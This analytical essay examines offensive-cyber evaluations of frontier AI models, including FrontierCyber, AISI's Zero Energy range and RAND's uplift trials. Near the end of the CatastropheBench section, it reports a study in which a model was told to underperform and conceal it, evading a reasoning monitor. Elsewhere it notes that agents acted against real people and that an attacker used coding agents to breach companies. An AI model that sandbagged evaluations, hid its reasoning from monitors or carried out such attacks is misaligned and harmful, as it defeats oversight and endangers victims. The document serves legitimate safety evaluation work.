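Independent tests on real products are useful because most cyber benchmarks use flaws that someone planted or that are already public, and a model can score higher on either kind by remembering its training data. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) describes a test by Irregular in which the open-weight model GLM-5.3 looked for flaws planted in open-source code. Remembered code had helped the model in about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. A model that knows the original program can notice what the examiner changed, even without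 internet access.

Irregular's *FrontierCyber* introduces a benchmark without planted flaws. Its targets are real phones, routers, databases, browsers and other software, and the model isn't told where to look. Each challenge fixes three things:

- The environment is the system under attack, with its settings and defences.
- The objective is what the model must achieve, such as reading a protected file or running code on a server.
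- The configuration is the model's starting position, including its tools, its information and its budget of time or tokens.

In one challenge, the model starts with access to a phone's browser and has to reach the owner's contacts. In another, it can reach the phone only by text message, and one model tried to use the message to trigger the voice assistant. To prove success, the model must produce a hidden flag, a secret value it can obtain only by achieving the objective. Irregular also looks for partial progress. For example, it installs an app with a unique name on a phone. A browser has no legitimate way to learn which apps are installed, so if a model attacking through the browser mentions the name in its reasoning, it has probably found a leak.

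Nobody knows the solution to a FrontierCyber challenge in advance, so Irregular has to estimate its difficulty from features such as how closely researchers have already examined the software, how many flaws the attack will probably need and how strong the defences are. It then sorts the challenges into Easy, Medium, Hard and Elite bands. After the tests, experts study how the models succeeded or failed and correct the estimates.

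The difficulty also changes over time. A software update can close the only way in, while a newly published flaw can let a model use a known vulnerability instead of finding an unknown one. Irregular handles updates by recording a snapshot, a fixed set of challenges with exact software versions and rules. But people can still publish flaws in those versions, and later models may learn about them in training. Irregular therefore compares models only if they were tested on the same snapshot at the same time.

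Some challenges use an old software version with a known flaw to test whether the model can exploit it under realistic conditions. The number of challenges a model solves is therefore not the number of zero-days it found.

### Astra's results

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, or 38%. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 of the same set, or 15%.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
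|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |

Both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, which should not happen if the bands are right. Astra's nine-point difference could be chance. If each band had 80 challenges, for instance, two equally hard bands would differ by at least that much nearly a quarter of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol's results are harder to attribute to chance, because its success rate was almost the same in all three lower bands, so the predicted difficulty of a challenge had hardly any relation to whether the model succeeded. Irregular acknowledges single predictions can be wrong and says capability should be judged across the whole suite. Any claim about the level of difficulty a model has reached depends on the bands, unlike the overall rise from 34 to 86.

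Astra failed all seven Elite challenges, but seven is too few to show much. They were probably harder for Astra than the Hard ones, since otherwise it would have failed all seven only about 3% of the time. However, a model able to solve one such challenge in ten would still fail all seven nearly half the time.

OpenAI also reports Irregular's finding that, across all the benchmarks, each successful solution cost about a third as much with Astra as with GPT-5.6 Sol, assuming the same price per token. This bears on the scale test because, at equal token prices, an attacker with a fixed budget could expect about three times as many successes on tasks like these.

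### Three findings from real products

Irregular describes three of the zero-days that Astra found, without naming the products. The first is in a widely used open-source database. Astra exploited a memory-handling error to run its own code on the server. The flaw affected several lines of the product, including the newest release at the time. An attacker would need to reach the server over a network, and well-run organisations usually keep their databases off the open internet.

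The second finding is a similar error in the part of a common browser that runs web programs. Astra again ran its own code, but Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox for this challenge. With ordinary settings, the attacker would need another flaw to escape the sandbox.

The third is a flaw in an up-to-date phone that let an app with permission to read text messages, but not to change them, alter or delete them. This is a real but modest failure of the phone's protections, since the victim must already have installed the app and let it read their messages.

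The database flaw comes closest of the three to giving an attacker an outsized advantage, because one exploit could work on many servers. Irregular is reporting all three flaws to the makers.

### Hardened or fully hardened?

OpenAI rated Astra Critical for its ability to attack hardened systems, but Irregular reported that Astra's success did not extend to "fully hardened targets". The two companies may use "hardened" differently, and neither defines it in its published results. Irregular would presumably not call a browser fully hardened when its sandbox is off, and a database can be up to date and well configured without having every available defence.

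But different definitions are unlikely to be the whole explanation. OpenAI reports that Astra compromised the official release of a hardened browser and escaped the browser's sandbox. Unless that browser was unusually weak, this should count as a success against a hardened target by almost any definition.

The two companies also tested the model in different ways. In OpenAI's browser test, Astra had web access, up to 64 copies of itself and 41 hours in total. Irregular ran 226 challenges and gave the model no access to the public internet. Irregular also fixed its challenges in advance and reported the failures, whereas OpenAI says it ran several long tests and describes two successes. Both reports could be accurate if, for example, Astra can break one fully hardened target in ten. OpenAI could then find a success by trying enough targets or giving the model enough time, while Irregular could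 easily see none in a small group of very hard challenges.

Precaution explains OpenAI's August announcement well. Treating a model as Critical by mistake would set the company back some weeks, whereas treating a Critical model as High might lead it to release a dangerous tool without enough protection. Precaution explains the September rating less well, because by then OpenAI claimed that Astra met the threshold.

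The public evidence for that claim is strong on Astra's skill but weaker on the range of systems it can attack. The first route to Critical requires exploits in "many" hardened critical systems. OpenAI has described exploits in one browser and one operating system in detail, along with zero-days in V8 and in its sandbox tests. None of the published tests covers industrial control systems or international finance, which both appear in OpenAI's own worst-case scenarios. The browser attack also fits part of the second route, since Astra received only a goal and worked out the whole attack itself. However, the target was a single program rather than an organisation with several layers of defence. The rating is a reasonable judgement, but outsiders cannot confirm it from what OpenAI has published.

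In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that Astra had taken over a hardened simulated network in every completed run, which is further evidence for the second route.

### Evasion hardly improved

Irregular's Atomic Challenges are 22 short tasks in three areas: simulated network attacks, finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and evasion. GPT-5.6 Sol had average success rates of 94% in network attacks and 85% in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and Astra reached 100% in both. Evasion matters because breaking in is of limited use if the defenders notice and throw the attacker out. In this area, Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51%.

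Evasion had the most room for improvement but barely improved. Astra solved 20 of the 22 tasks at least once and never failed in the other two areas, so the two tasks it never solved must have been evasion tasks. The test is small and could miss a modest gain, but it would probably have shown a jump like the one on FrontierCyber.

Avoiding detection matters for the hardened-target test because a well-defended organisation relies on people and software that watch for intruders, as well as on patches. In the campaign that Hutchins and colleagues studied, defenders stopped attackers who had a zero-day because they recognised other parts of the attack. A model that was often caught would also keep revealing the new flaws it found to defenders. FrontierCyber does not yet measure whether a model can avoid detection, though Irregular says it could add challenges in which the model must reach its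 goal without setting off alarms. The Zero Energy result does not measure this either, because no human or AI defenders were responding to the attack, as Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports.

Astra did improve at carrying out long operations. CyScenarioBench, another of Irregular's tests, requires a model to plan an attack with many dependent steps and recover when one fails. Irregular leaves these planning skills out of its taxonomy. Astra's average success rate was 59%, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra completed nine of the ten scenarios at least once, while Sol completed six.

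Open-weight models are further behind on these tasks. Help Net Security reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 CyScenarioBench scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an open-weight model. Astra was tested on a different set of scenarios, so the two scores are not directly comparable. GLM-5.3 refused none of the tasks.

### CatastropheBench and newer models

*Introducing CatastropheBench* (July 2026), by the security company ZeroPath, describes a harder test of the same basic idea. Models must find a zero-day in some of the most important software on the internet and use it to run code on another machine. The seven current targets are the browser Firefox, the remote-login program OpenSSH, the databases PostgreSQL and MySQL, and three programs that run websites: nginx, Apache httpd and Apache Tomcat. ZeroPath also added older versions of six projects, from 2010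 and 2015, which it expected to be easier.

The model has the source code but no internet access. To succeed, its exploit must start the one program on the target that can read a secret stored there. ZeroPath then runs the exploit again on a fresh copy of the target and on a second copy built for a different version of Linux. An exploit that works only on the first copy gets half marks, because it may depend on details of that build. Before relying on the results, ZeroPath checked the method on two deliberately vulnerable programs to make sure the test would register a real success.

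GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 both scored zero, even on the software from 2010. But each model made only 19 runs, the same as the number of targets, so it probably had one try at each. A model that succeeded in 5% of its attempts would fail 19 times in a row about 38% of the time. Claude Opus 5 also refused ten of its runs, which leaves nine real attempts. ZeroPath used each company's standard tools rather than a system built for this kind of research. The zeros therefore show that these models could not do such work reliably and cheaply, but they don't rule out occasional success with a larger budget.

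ZeroPath's results also predate both Astra and GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced in November as a model trained to find and confirm exploitable flaws. Irregular and OpenAI have since reported that Astra can exploit new flaws in a widely used database and in a current browser to run code, and CatastropheBench includes targets of both kinds. Neither company has named the affected products, so they may not be on ZeroPath's list, but the reports are a reason not to assume that Astra would also score zero.

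OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, in November. The blogger thezvi writes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI also rated this model Critical, but that Irregular's results showed no improvement over GPT-6 Astra. He considers the new model moderately more capable overall and notes that the UK AI Security Institute placed it at the frontier for cyber skills.

A flat score could mean that progress has slowed, that the tests no longer capture it, or that the model held back. According to thezvi, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of detecting when it was being evaluated. To study deliberate underperformance, OpenAI had already told GPT-6 Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read the model's reasoning caught this less than 11% of the time, compared with nearly 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because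 Astra was following instructions, the experiment does not show that any model has held back in a real evaluation, but OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch one that did.

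## Taking over a hardened network in the UK institute's cyber ranges

Most of the tests of GPT-6 Astra gave it a single program or device to break. An organisation's network has many machines, and an attacker who gets into one still has to find the next, obtain a login that works there and recover from mistakes. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests these skills with cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for a human or AI attacker to break into. On 1 December 2026, AISI announced that two OpenAI models had taken over its hardest range, which it had designed to be well defended.

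### From single tasks to whole attacks

AISI also uses 95 narrow tasks that each test one skill, such as reverse engineering or web exploitation. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports average scores of 71.4% for GPT-5.5 and 68.6% for Claude Mythos Preview on AISI's expert-level tasks. The gap is within the margin of error, as The Decoder notes, so the two models looked about equally skilled.

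Each step in a range depends on the ones before it, so small failure rates compound. A model that completed each of 32 steps 95% of the time, with no retries, would finish the whole attack only about 19% of the time. Models can retry, so this calculation is too pessimistic for a model that detects its mistakes. But a model that doesn't recognise a dead end can use up its whole budget there. Models also have to keep track of which machines they have seen and which passwords they have found over many hours of work.

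The Last Ones range simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The network has about 20 machines in four subnets (sections of the network), and a complete attack takes 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours, according to The Decoder. A second range, Cooling Tower, simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, which operates physical equipment.

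AISI ran both ranges with seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With a budget of 10 million tokens, average progress on The Last Ones rose from 1.7 steps for GPT-4o, the oldest model, to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, the newest. The best single run reached step 22. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of a plateau. This requires no extra skill from the person running the model, so an attacker could make further progress just by spending more money.

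### Results on the first two ranges

Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones in April 2026. The results for the following months were:

| Reported | Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | First model to complete it | Not completed |
| Spring 2026, first report | GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 attempts | Not completed |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 attempts | No new figure |
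| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 attempts | 3 of 10 attempts |

Digital Watch took its count of 2 in 10 for GPT-5.5 from AISI's first evaluation of the model, and AISI's May update gave 3 in 10. The later figure is better to quote, but the difference could easily be chance. If a model succeeded a quarter of the time, two sets of ten attempts would give different counts about four times in five.

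The gap between GPT-5.5 and the newer Mythos Preview is also less certain than it looks. If the two models were equally good, chance alone would split their nine successes in 20 combined attempts at least as unevenly as six to three over a third of the time. The progress since February is much clearer, because no model in AISI's earlier comparison had got past step 22.

AISI tested a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of Mythos Preview, which performed better than the earlier one but had the same product name. AISI warned that newer checkpoints can noticeably change its estimates of what the best models can do. An evaluation therefore describes one version of a model, and developers may already have a stronger one.

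Cooling Tower has fewer steps than The Last Ones but went unsolved for longer, so the number of steps is a poor guide to difficulty. In April, AISI reported that Mythos Preview had got stuck in Cooling Tower's ordinary office systems. Its failure is therefore little evidence of how skilled it is with industrial equipment.

By mid-2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result on The Last Ones, ahead of Claude Mythos 5. Neither range could show how such models would perform against a hardened target, because AISI had deliberately put a weak path into each. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks that it already had access to.

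### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a range without a planted attack path. It represents the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The US security company SpecterOps helped build the range, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security design.

Companies that run Windows usually manage accounts and permissions through Microsoft's Active Directory, and anyone who controls its main administrator account can control all the machines it manages. According to Help Net Security, Zero Energy has three separate installations of Active Directory, called forests, for corporate, management and research systems, which makes it harder for an intruder who takes over one to reach the others. Administrators have a dedicated workstation for sensitive work, so their passwords are less likely to end up on an infected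 machine. The network signs or encrypts its internal traffic, and endpoint protection software watches individual computers for malicious activity.

Each model started on a machine with standard hacking tools and a network connection, but no login to the company's systems. It had to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research forest and prove it by recovering the hash of the main administrator's password, which Windows stores instead of the password itself. AISI gave the models this objective but no advice on how to achieve it.

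| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that an infrastructure problem cut short one further run of GPT-6 Astra. Even if that run counts as a failure, the model succeeded in 11 of 12. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times in a row. It could still fail on other runs, but a model with a success rate of 78% would succeed 12 times in a row only about 5% of the time.

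GPT-6.2 Astra used 73.1 million tokens in its median run, less than the 100 million that AISI had allowed models on the much easier Last Ones. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Irregular's tests had found no improvement between the two Astra models, according to the blogger thezvi. Success rates on Zero Energy don't distinguish them either, but the newer model took little more than a third of the older one's time and cost about two-fifths as much.

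Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the range.

Success on Zero Energy means something different from success on an ordinary range, because AISI planted no path through it and knew of none. The designer of an ordinary range builds in a solution, usually from familiar kinds of mistake, so a model can do well by checking for each kind in turn. According to AISI's technical report, quoted by Help Net Security, the models on Zero Energy formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. They drew on cryptography, operating system internals and network protocol analysis. AISI had not seen models work this way in its earlier ranges.

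However, a network can contain a weakness that nobody planted on purpose, and Zero Energy had at least one.

### The router error and other caveats

A mistake in the range's router let the models disguise their connections as ones from inside the network. This made the test easier because the models could skip the first stage of the attack, which was breaking into the company's outward-facing machines. They could directly reach protected internal services and domain controllers, the servers that run Active Directory. The mistake may also have let them bypass some of the isolation between parts of the network, which AISI plans to strengthen in the next version.

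Because of the error, the result is weaker evidence about breaking in from outside than about what an attacker can do once inside. Security testers often start inside the network, which they call "assumed compromise", because one employee who opens the wrong file can give an attacker a foothold. However, the Astra models had no login, while an attacker who takes over an employee's computer usually gets that employee's access too. A real company can easily misconfigure a router and believe its network is better protected than it is, so the error is realistic in that respect.

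The lack of defenders probably made a bigger difference. Endpoint protection ran automatically, but there was no security operations centre, the team that watches for alerts, and no person or AI system responded to the attack. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15 hours, and a real team might have disconnected a machine or changed a password at any point in that time. But many companies have nobody watching at night, and an attack of that length that began at six in the evening would finish after nine the next morning.

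AISI also switched off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that keeps login secrets in an isolated part of memory, because it did not work well on the simulated machines. This made the attack easier, since intruders often steal such secrets from one computer and use them to get into another. Credential Guard could have blocked some routes to the administrator's hash, but it would not have protected the hash in the domain controller's central password database.

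The machines only had patches from before September 2026, while AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November. This again favours the attacker, because the models could use flaws that a company with newer patches would have fixed. The advantage was probably limited for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI released that model on 3 September, so it can't have learned in training about flaws that became public later in the autumn. AISI had also turned off internet access, so the model would have had to find those flaws itself.

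AISI had also disabled the models' cyber safeguards. The results therefore overstate what an ordinary customer could do with the public version, though not the models' skill. The test without safeguards is the relevant one for someone who steals a model, gets around its safeguards or runs an equally capable open-weight model.

Other conditions made the test harder or had mixed effects. Without the internet, the models could not look up documentation or download tools. AISI had tightened internet access in its cyber tests after agents in an earlier evaluation took action against real people, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). AISI also expects that a larger budget, better supporting software or a human adviser could improve the results. Zero Energy had no employees for the models to deceive and none of the forgotten old machines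 that give attackers an easy way into many real networks. It was also small, and it had no cloud services, so the test did not cover the systems most companies now use to manage logins.

These caveats limit how far the results apply to real companies, but they do not easily explain the difference between the models. GPT-5.6 Sol had been the best model on The Last Ones a few months earlier, yet it failed every time here. If it faced the same router error, old patches and missing defenders, it failed despite having the same help.

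### How the National Cyber Security Centre reads it

The NCSC responded the same day with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), by its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh. He called the result a significant step up in capability but warned, in a remark quoted by Infosecurity Magazine, that it is not proof that "AI can reliably compromise any hardened organization today". The result also provides no evidence that a model could evade a capable security operations team.

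Haigh was more worried about ordinary networks. He thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British companies' networks on their own, given the security practices that the NCSC commonly sees. He gave no figure for that share. His inference is reasonable, because Zero Energy may have been more secure than many real networks. But AISI did not test a typical company's network, which might have weak configuration and a good monitoring service.

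Haigh's forecast about open-weight models is less certain. According to Help Net Security, he thinks they trail the best closed models by four to six months, so models comparable to GPT-6 Astra will probably become available to download during 2027. Astra was released in September 2026, so a lag of that length would end between January and March. AISI had earlier cautioned that its estimate of the lag could not predict whether open-weight models would match the recent jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and the same doubt applies to Astra, which made another jump. But even a lag of twelve months, twice Haigh's upper figure, would end in 2027.

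Haigh advised organisations to treat any assessment of their cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. He also recommended removing unnecessary systems from the internet, patching flaws within hours, monitoring continuously and practising how to isolate and recover machines. He acknowledged that none of this advice was new. Monitoring and isolation could stop even an attack that used only zero-days, so the lack of defenders matters a lot when interpreting Zero Energy.

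### What active defenders would add

Zero Energy was only partly hardened. Its design was strong by the standards of most companies, but it lacked Credential Guard and a response team, its patches were slightly out of date, and its router was badly configured. The result therefore partly meets the hardened-target test. The Astra models can repeatedly take over a carefully designed network if they can reach its internal systems and nobody responds. Irregular had seen no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and this result does not contradict that.

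Constantin reports that AISI believes the results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both models. The results do support that rating, but they come from only one network with one fixed objective.

There is little evidence on detection, and most of it predates Astra. Woodward and Rogoyski cite the NCSC's March 2026 observation that attacks by AI models tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. In June, *AgentCyberRange* (2026), which introduced an open set of test networks, found that agents could alter malicious files to get past the defences on a machine but still left warning signals. Irregular measured almost no improvement in evasion from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra.

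Alias Robotics' *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* claims that attackers' success rate fell to between 0% and 55% when an automated defender closed connections and changed rules during the attack. The company promotes its own AI security software, so it has an interest in the result. The range is also too wide to indicate what would happen on a network like Zero Energy, though it suggests that the choice of network and defender could determine whether an attack succeeds.

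AISI plans to test the next version of Zero Energy with starting positions both outside and inside the network. This would separate the skill of getting in from that of moving through the network, but it would not measure detection. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* argues that evaluations should include active defenders, because models may soon complete ranges of passive, vulnerable systems too easily for the results to be useful.

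A useful test would run the same range with and without a trained response team. The team should not know when an attack will begin, and it should be able to disconnect machines and reset passwords. The network would also need simulated employees who log in, move files and make mistakes, because an intruder stands out far more on a quiet network. The main result would be the share of runs in which the model reaches its goal before the defenders remove it. Evaluators should also record when the first alert appeared and whether anyone acted on it, since otherwise they could mistake a slow team for a stealthy model. Having human experts attack the same network would show how good the defenders were.

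Speed could matter as much as stealth, because a faster model can be more dangerous to a defended network without being any better at hiding. Suppose, as an invented example, that defenders have a 5% chance each hour of noticing the attack and ending it. GPT-6 Astra, at its median time of 42.6 hours, would finish without being stopped about 11% of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra would do so about 45% of the time at its median of 15.4 hours, and about 76% of the time if it always matched its fastest run.

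To fully meet the hardened-target test, a model would have to regularly reach its goal against a capable team that learns from each attempt.

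## Expert skill for novices in the RAND studies

AI models attacked on their own in AISI's cyber ranges, but most attackers are people, whose abilities depend on knowledge that normally takes years to learn. A model that supplied this knowledge on request would give beginners an advantage that only a minority of attackers have. AISI commissioned the American research organisation RAND to measure how much AI helps less skilled attackers. The chatbots of 2025 gave them little clear benefit. Within months, RAND ran a newer AI system on the same challenges, and it solved all of them with almost no human help.

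### A trial with 157 people

Uplift is the improvement in a person's results from having AI, compared with people who don't have it. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised controlled trial that measured uplift by assigning access to AI at random. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted hacking challenges in network operations, operating system exploitation, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. They ranged from novices to technically skilled people, some with a background in cyber security. Half could use AI models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The other half were in control groups without AI.

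The challenges made up three attack chains, each a series of tasks leading to a final goal. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. Among those who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times faster.

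These figures fit the idea that AI narrows the gap between beginners and skilled people, but Aguirre and colleagues call the evidence limited, and most of their completion estimates were not statistically significant. Small groups produce very uncertain results. For example, if there were 39 novices with AI and 39 without, and 30% of those without it finished the easiest chain, an uplift of 18 points would have a 95% confidence interval from about -3 to 39 points. AI might have made no difference to novices or more than doubled their success rate. The 13-point gap between novices and technical participants would be even less certain, with an interval from about -17 to 43 points if both groups were that size.

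A lack of statistical significance is therefore weak evidence that AI does not help. If half the control group succeeded, a trial with all 157 participants combined would miss a real uplift of less than about 16 percentage points more than half the time. The harder chains provided even less evidence about whether AI helps people finish. If AI got someone halfway through a chain that they would otherwise have abandoned at the start, both attempts would still count as failures.

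Counting steps avoids this problem. *Script Kiddie Uplift* describes a study in which 38 novices made 101 attempts at eight hacking tasks, each divided into steps. ("Script kiddie" is slang for someone who attacks with other people's programs.) Novices who received AI-written code got nearly one step further on average. Step counts show progress more clearly, but one more step does not necessarily bring an attacker closer to a successful break-in.

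In RAND's trial, AI helped novices most on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, because AI seemed to give people some basic skills, or the motivation to continue, more than it improved their work at every stage. They advise companies to prepare for more persistent attackers.

Because of their safeguards, the models refused at least one request from half the participants with AI, and 40% of those participants needed three or more follow-ups. An attacker with an unrestricted model might therefore gain more than the trial measured.

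### What randomisation settles

Without random assignment, people who choose to use AI may already be more skilled or more motivated than those who don't. In the NeuroGrid hacking contest, about 73% of the 120 AI-assisted teams solved at least one challenge, compared with 46% of the 958 human-only teams, according to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* (2026). But teams registered as either AI-assisted or human-only, so the difference might partly reflect the skill or motivation of the teams that entered with AI.

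It is also hard to tell from the contest who benefits most from AI. AI-assisted teams had a solve rate 3.2 times that of human-only teams overall, but only 1.69 times among the top 5%, which suggests that AI helped weaker teams most. Mitchell (2026), in *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies*, draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same contest. A team's final rank is a poor measure of the skill it started with, because the rank reflects any help from AI.

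Random assignment prevents the bias that arises when people choose for themselves whether to use AI. Two randomly chosen groups can still differ by chance, but statisticians can calculate how large such differences are likely to be. If the groups' results differ by more than that, access to AI is the likely cause.

This reasoning doesn't fully apply to RAND's speed figures, because they include only people who completed a challenge. If AI helps some weaker participants finish who would otherwise have failed, they will probably be slow and make the AI group look slower on average. The true gain in speed could then be larger than 2.2 times. A similar effect may explain why NeuroGrid's AI-assisted teams were slightly slower overall than its human-only teams, although the best AI-assisted teams were several times faster.

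*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes several ways even a randomised trial can go wrong. People in the control group may secretly use AI. If a fifth of them did so and benefited as much as the group given AI, a true uplift of 18 points would appear as about 14. A developer may also update the model during the study, so early and late participants use different systems.

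Even a well-run trial can fail to measure the skills needed for real cybercrime. A capture-the-flag task (a self-contained hacking exercise) has a known goal and carries no risk of arrest, while a criminal has to choose a victim, avoid detection and find a way to profit. The results also apply only to similar people using similar models, and random assignment does not show whether they would hold for determined criminals or the next generation of AI.

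### The same challenges with an AI agent

In a follow-up published in June 2026, RAND gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an Anthropic tool that lets a model run commands on a computer, using the newer Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. Human participants in the trial had rarely completed the harder challenges, even with a chatbot and eight hours.

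The researchers gave the agent simple instructions that contained no meaningful cyber knowledge, and mostly intervened only when a process got stuck. In one case, a model used another model's earlier progress on the same target, which saved time and money. RAND sees this as a warning that agents may exploit systems whose owners have not fully cleaned up after an earlier attack. Because of this head start, the model's time and cost do not show what a fresh attempt would take.

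RAND concludes that people without cyber expertise can now solve these challenges in under an hour if they can install Claude Code. That is a reasonable inference from the instructions, but the follow-up had no novice participants and no control group, so it measured the agent's skill rather than uplift. A beginner might not notice that a process was stuck, or might believe the agent when it wrongly reported success.

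The two results are compatible because people did different amounts of the work. A chatbot user has to understand the advice, turn it into commands, spot errors and decide what to ask next. An agent does most of this itself. In an invented example, a chain has ten steps, the model's advice is right 90% of the time, and a novice follows good advice correctly 80% of the time. With no retries, the novice finishes about 4% of the time, while an agent that follows the same advice perfectly finishes about 35% of the time. If a newer model gives the right advice 98% of the time, the agent's success rate rises to about 82%.

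RAND changed both the models and how they were used, so the follow-up can't show which change mattered more. To separate the two effects, researchers could run the 2025 models as agents and give people the 2026 models as chatbots.

### How quickly an uplift figure ages

The trial's newest models were from August 2025, but RAND published the results on 28 May 2026. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. AISI measures length by how long a task would take a human expert. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling every eight months. At the newer rate, the length would have grown about fourfold between the release of the trial's newest models and the publication of its results.

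AISI calls these measurements inexact predictors of performance, and they cover only models working alone. Uplift also depends on the people using the model, and the skills of a control group can change over time. Someone who has used AI for a year may have learned enough from it to do better without it than they did before. If almost every attacker already uses AI, a comparison with people who have none also becomes less relevant. It is then more useful to measure how much a new model adds to what attackers could do with the old one.

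The control group's results should remain useful for longer than the uplift figure because a new model does not directly change how well people work without AI. RAND could therefore compare the agent with its earlier participants. A better trial would randomly assign novices to work without AI, with an older model or with a current agent, and repeat this on fresh challenges of similar difficulty when a major model comes out. *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 16 people who run uplift studies, lists standard task sets and careful version control among the emerging solutions. Both would make successive trials easier to compare.

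### What attackers asked Claude to do

Trials use volunteers, but AI companies can observe some real attackers. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It matches each account's activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques.

Among these accounts, skill made little difference to the number of techniques used. The least skilled users employed about 16 on average and the most skilled about 20, according to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026). The company argues that AI can now do technical work for people who could not do it themselves. But the number of techniques doesn't show how well someone used them or whether an attack succeeded.

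The use of AI also moved towards later stages of attacks. Between the first and second halves of the year, its use for account discovery (finding valid user accounts inside a network) rose by 8.9%, while its use for phishing fell by 8.6%. Most AI use was still for preparation. Two-thirds of the 832 users had Claude help with malware, but only 54 used it for lateral movement (getting from one machine to others inside a network).

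Guru and colleagues also gave each user a risk score, based on the threat the person posed, how much the model contributed and how much harm could result. The share of users rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% to 56% between the two halves of the year, though Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise. Anthropic designed the score. The highest score went to a spying campaign that used 30 techniques, no more than some low-risk users. The campaign stood out because its operators had built a system in which Claude could carry out many stages of the attack by itself.

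The accounts are a selected sample. Anthropic could study only people it caught misusing Claude, so careful attackers and those who run open-weight models on their own machines are largely missing. It also chose accounts with enough recorded activity to classify, so a beginner who asked for one piece of malware and then left would probably not be in the data. This could make the remaining beginners look more versatile than beginners usually are, and may explain some of the similarity between 16 and 20 techniques.

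Despite these limits, the data shows that the chatbots in RAND's trial differed from the tools many attackers were already using. According to Guru and colleagues, 80% of the users misused Claude Code, the kind of tool that RAND tried only in its follow-up.

Researchers at OALABS recovered over 1,000 sessions with Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex from a server that a low-skilled attacker had broken into. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) reports that he often gave vague instructions such as "recon this", and that Claude looked for vulnerabilities, wrote exploits and collected data. The logs contain evidence of break-ins at 14 or more companies, but no confirmation that he made any money. AI supplied much of the technical skill he lacked, but he was still careless, and even asked Claude to edit a CV that contained his full name. The case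 came to light because of his mistakes, so it is weak evidence of how often such attackers succeed.

### More capable attackers, less of an edge

When a skill spreads, it stops being a cyber-strength for the people who already had it, because they lose their advantage over other attackers, but defenders face more people who can use it. In an invented example, 1,000 experts can exploit a certain kind of flaw, and each attacks ten organisations a year. AI then lets 50,000 beginners do the same, and each attacks two. The total rises elevenfold, from 10,000 attacks a year to 110,000, while the experts' share falls from 100% to about 9%.

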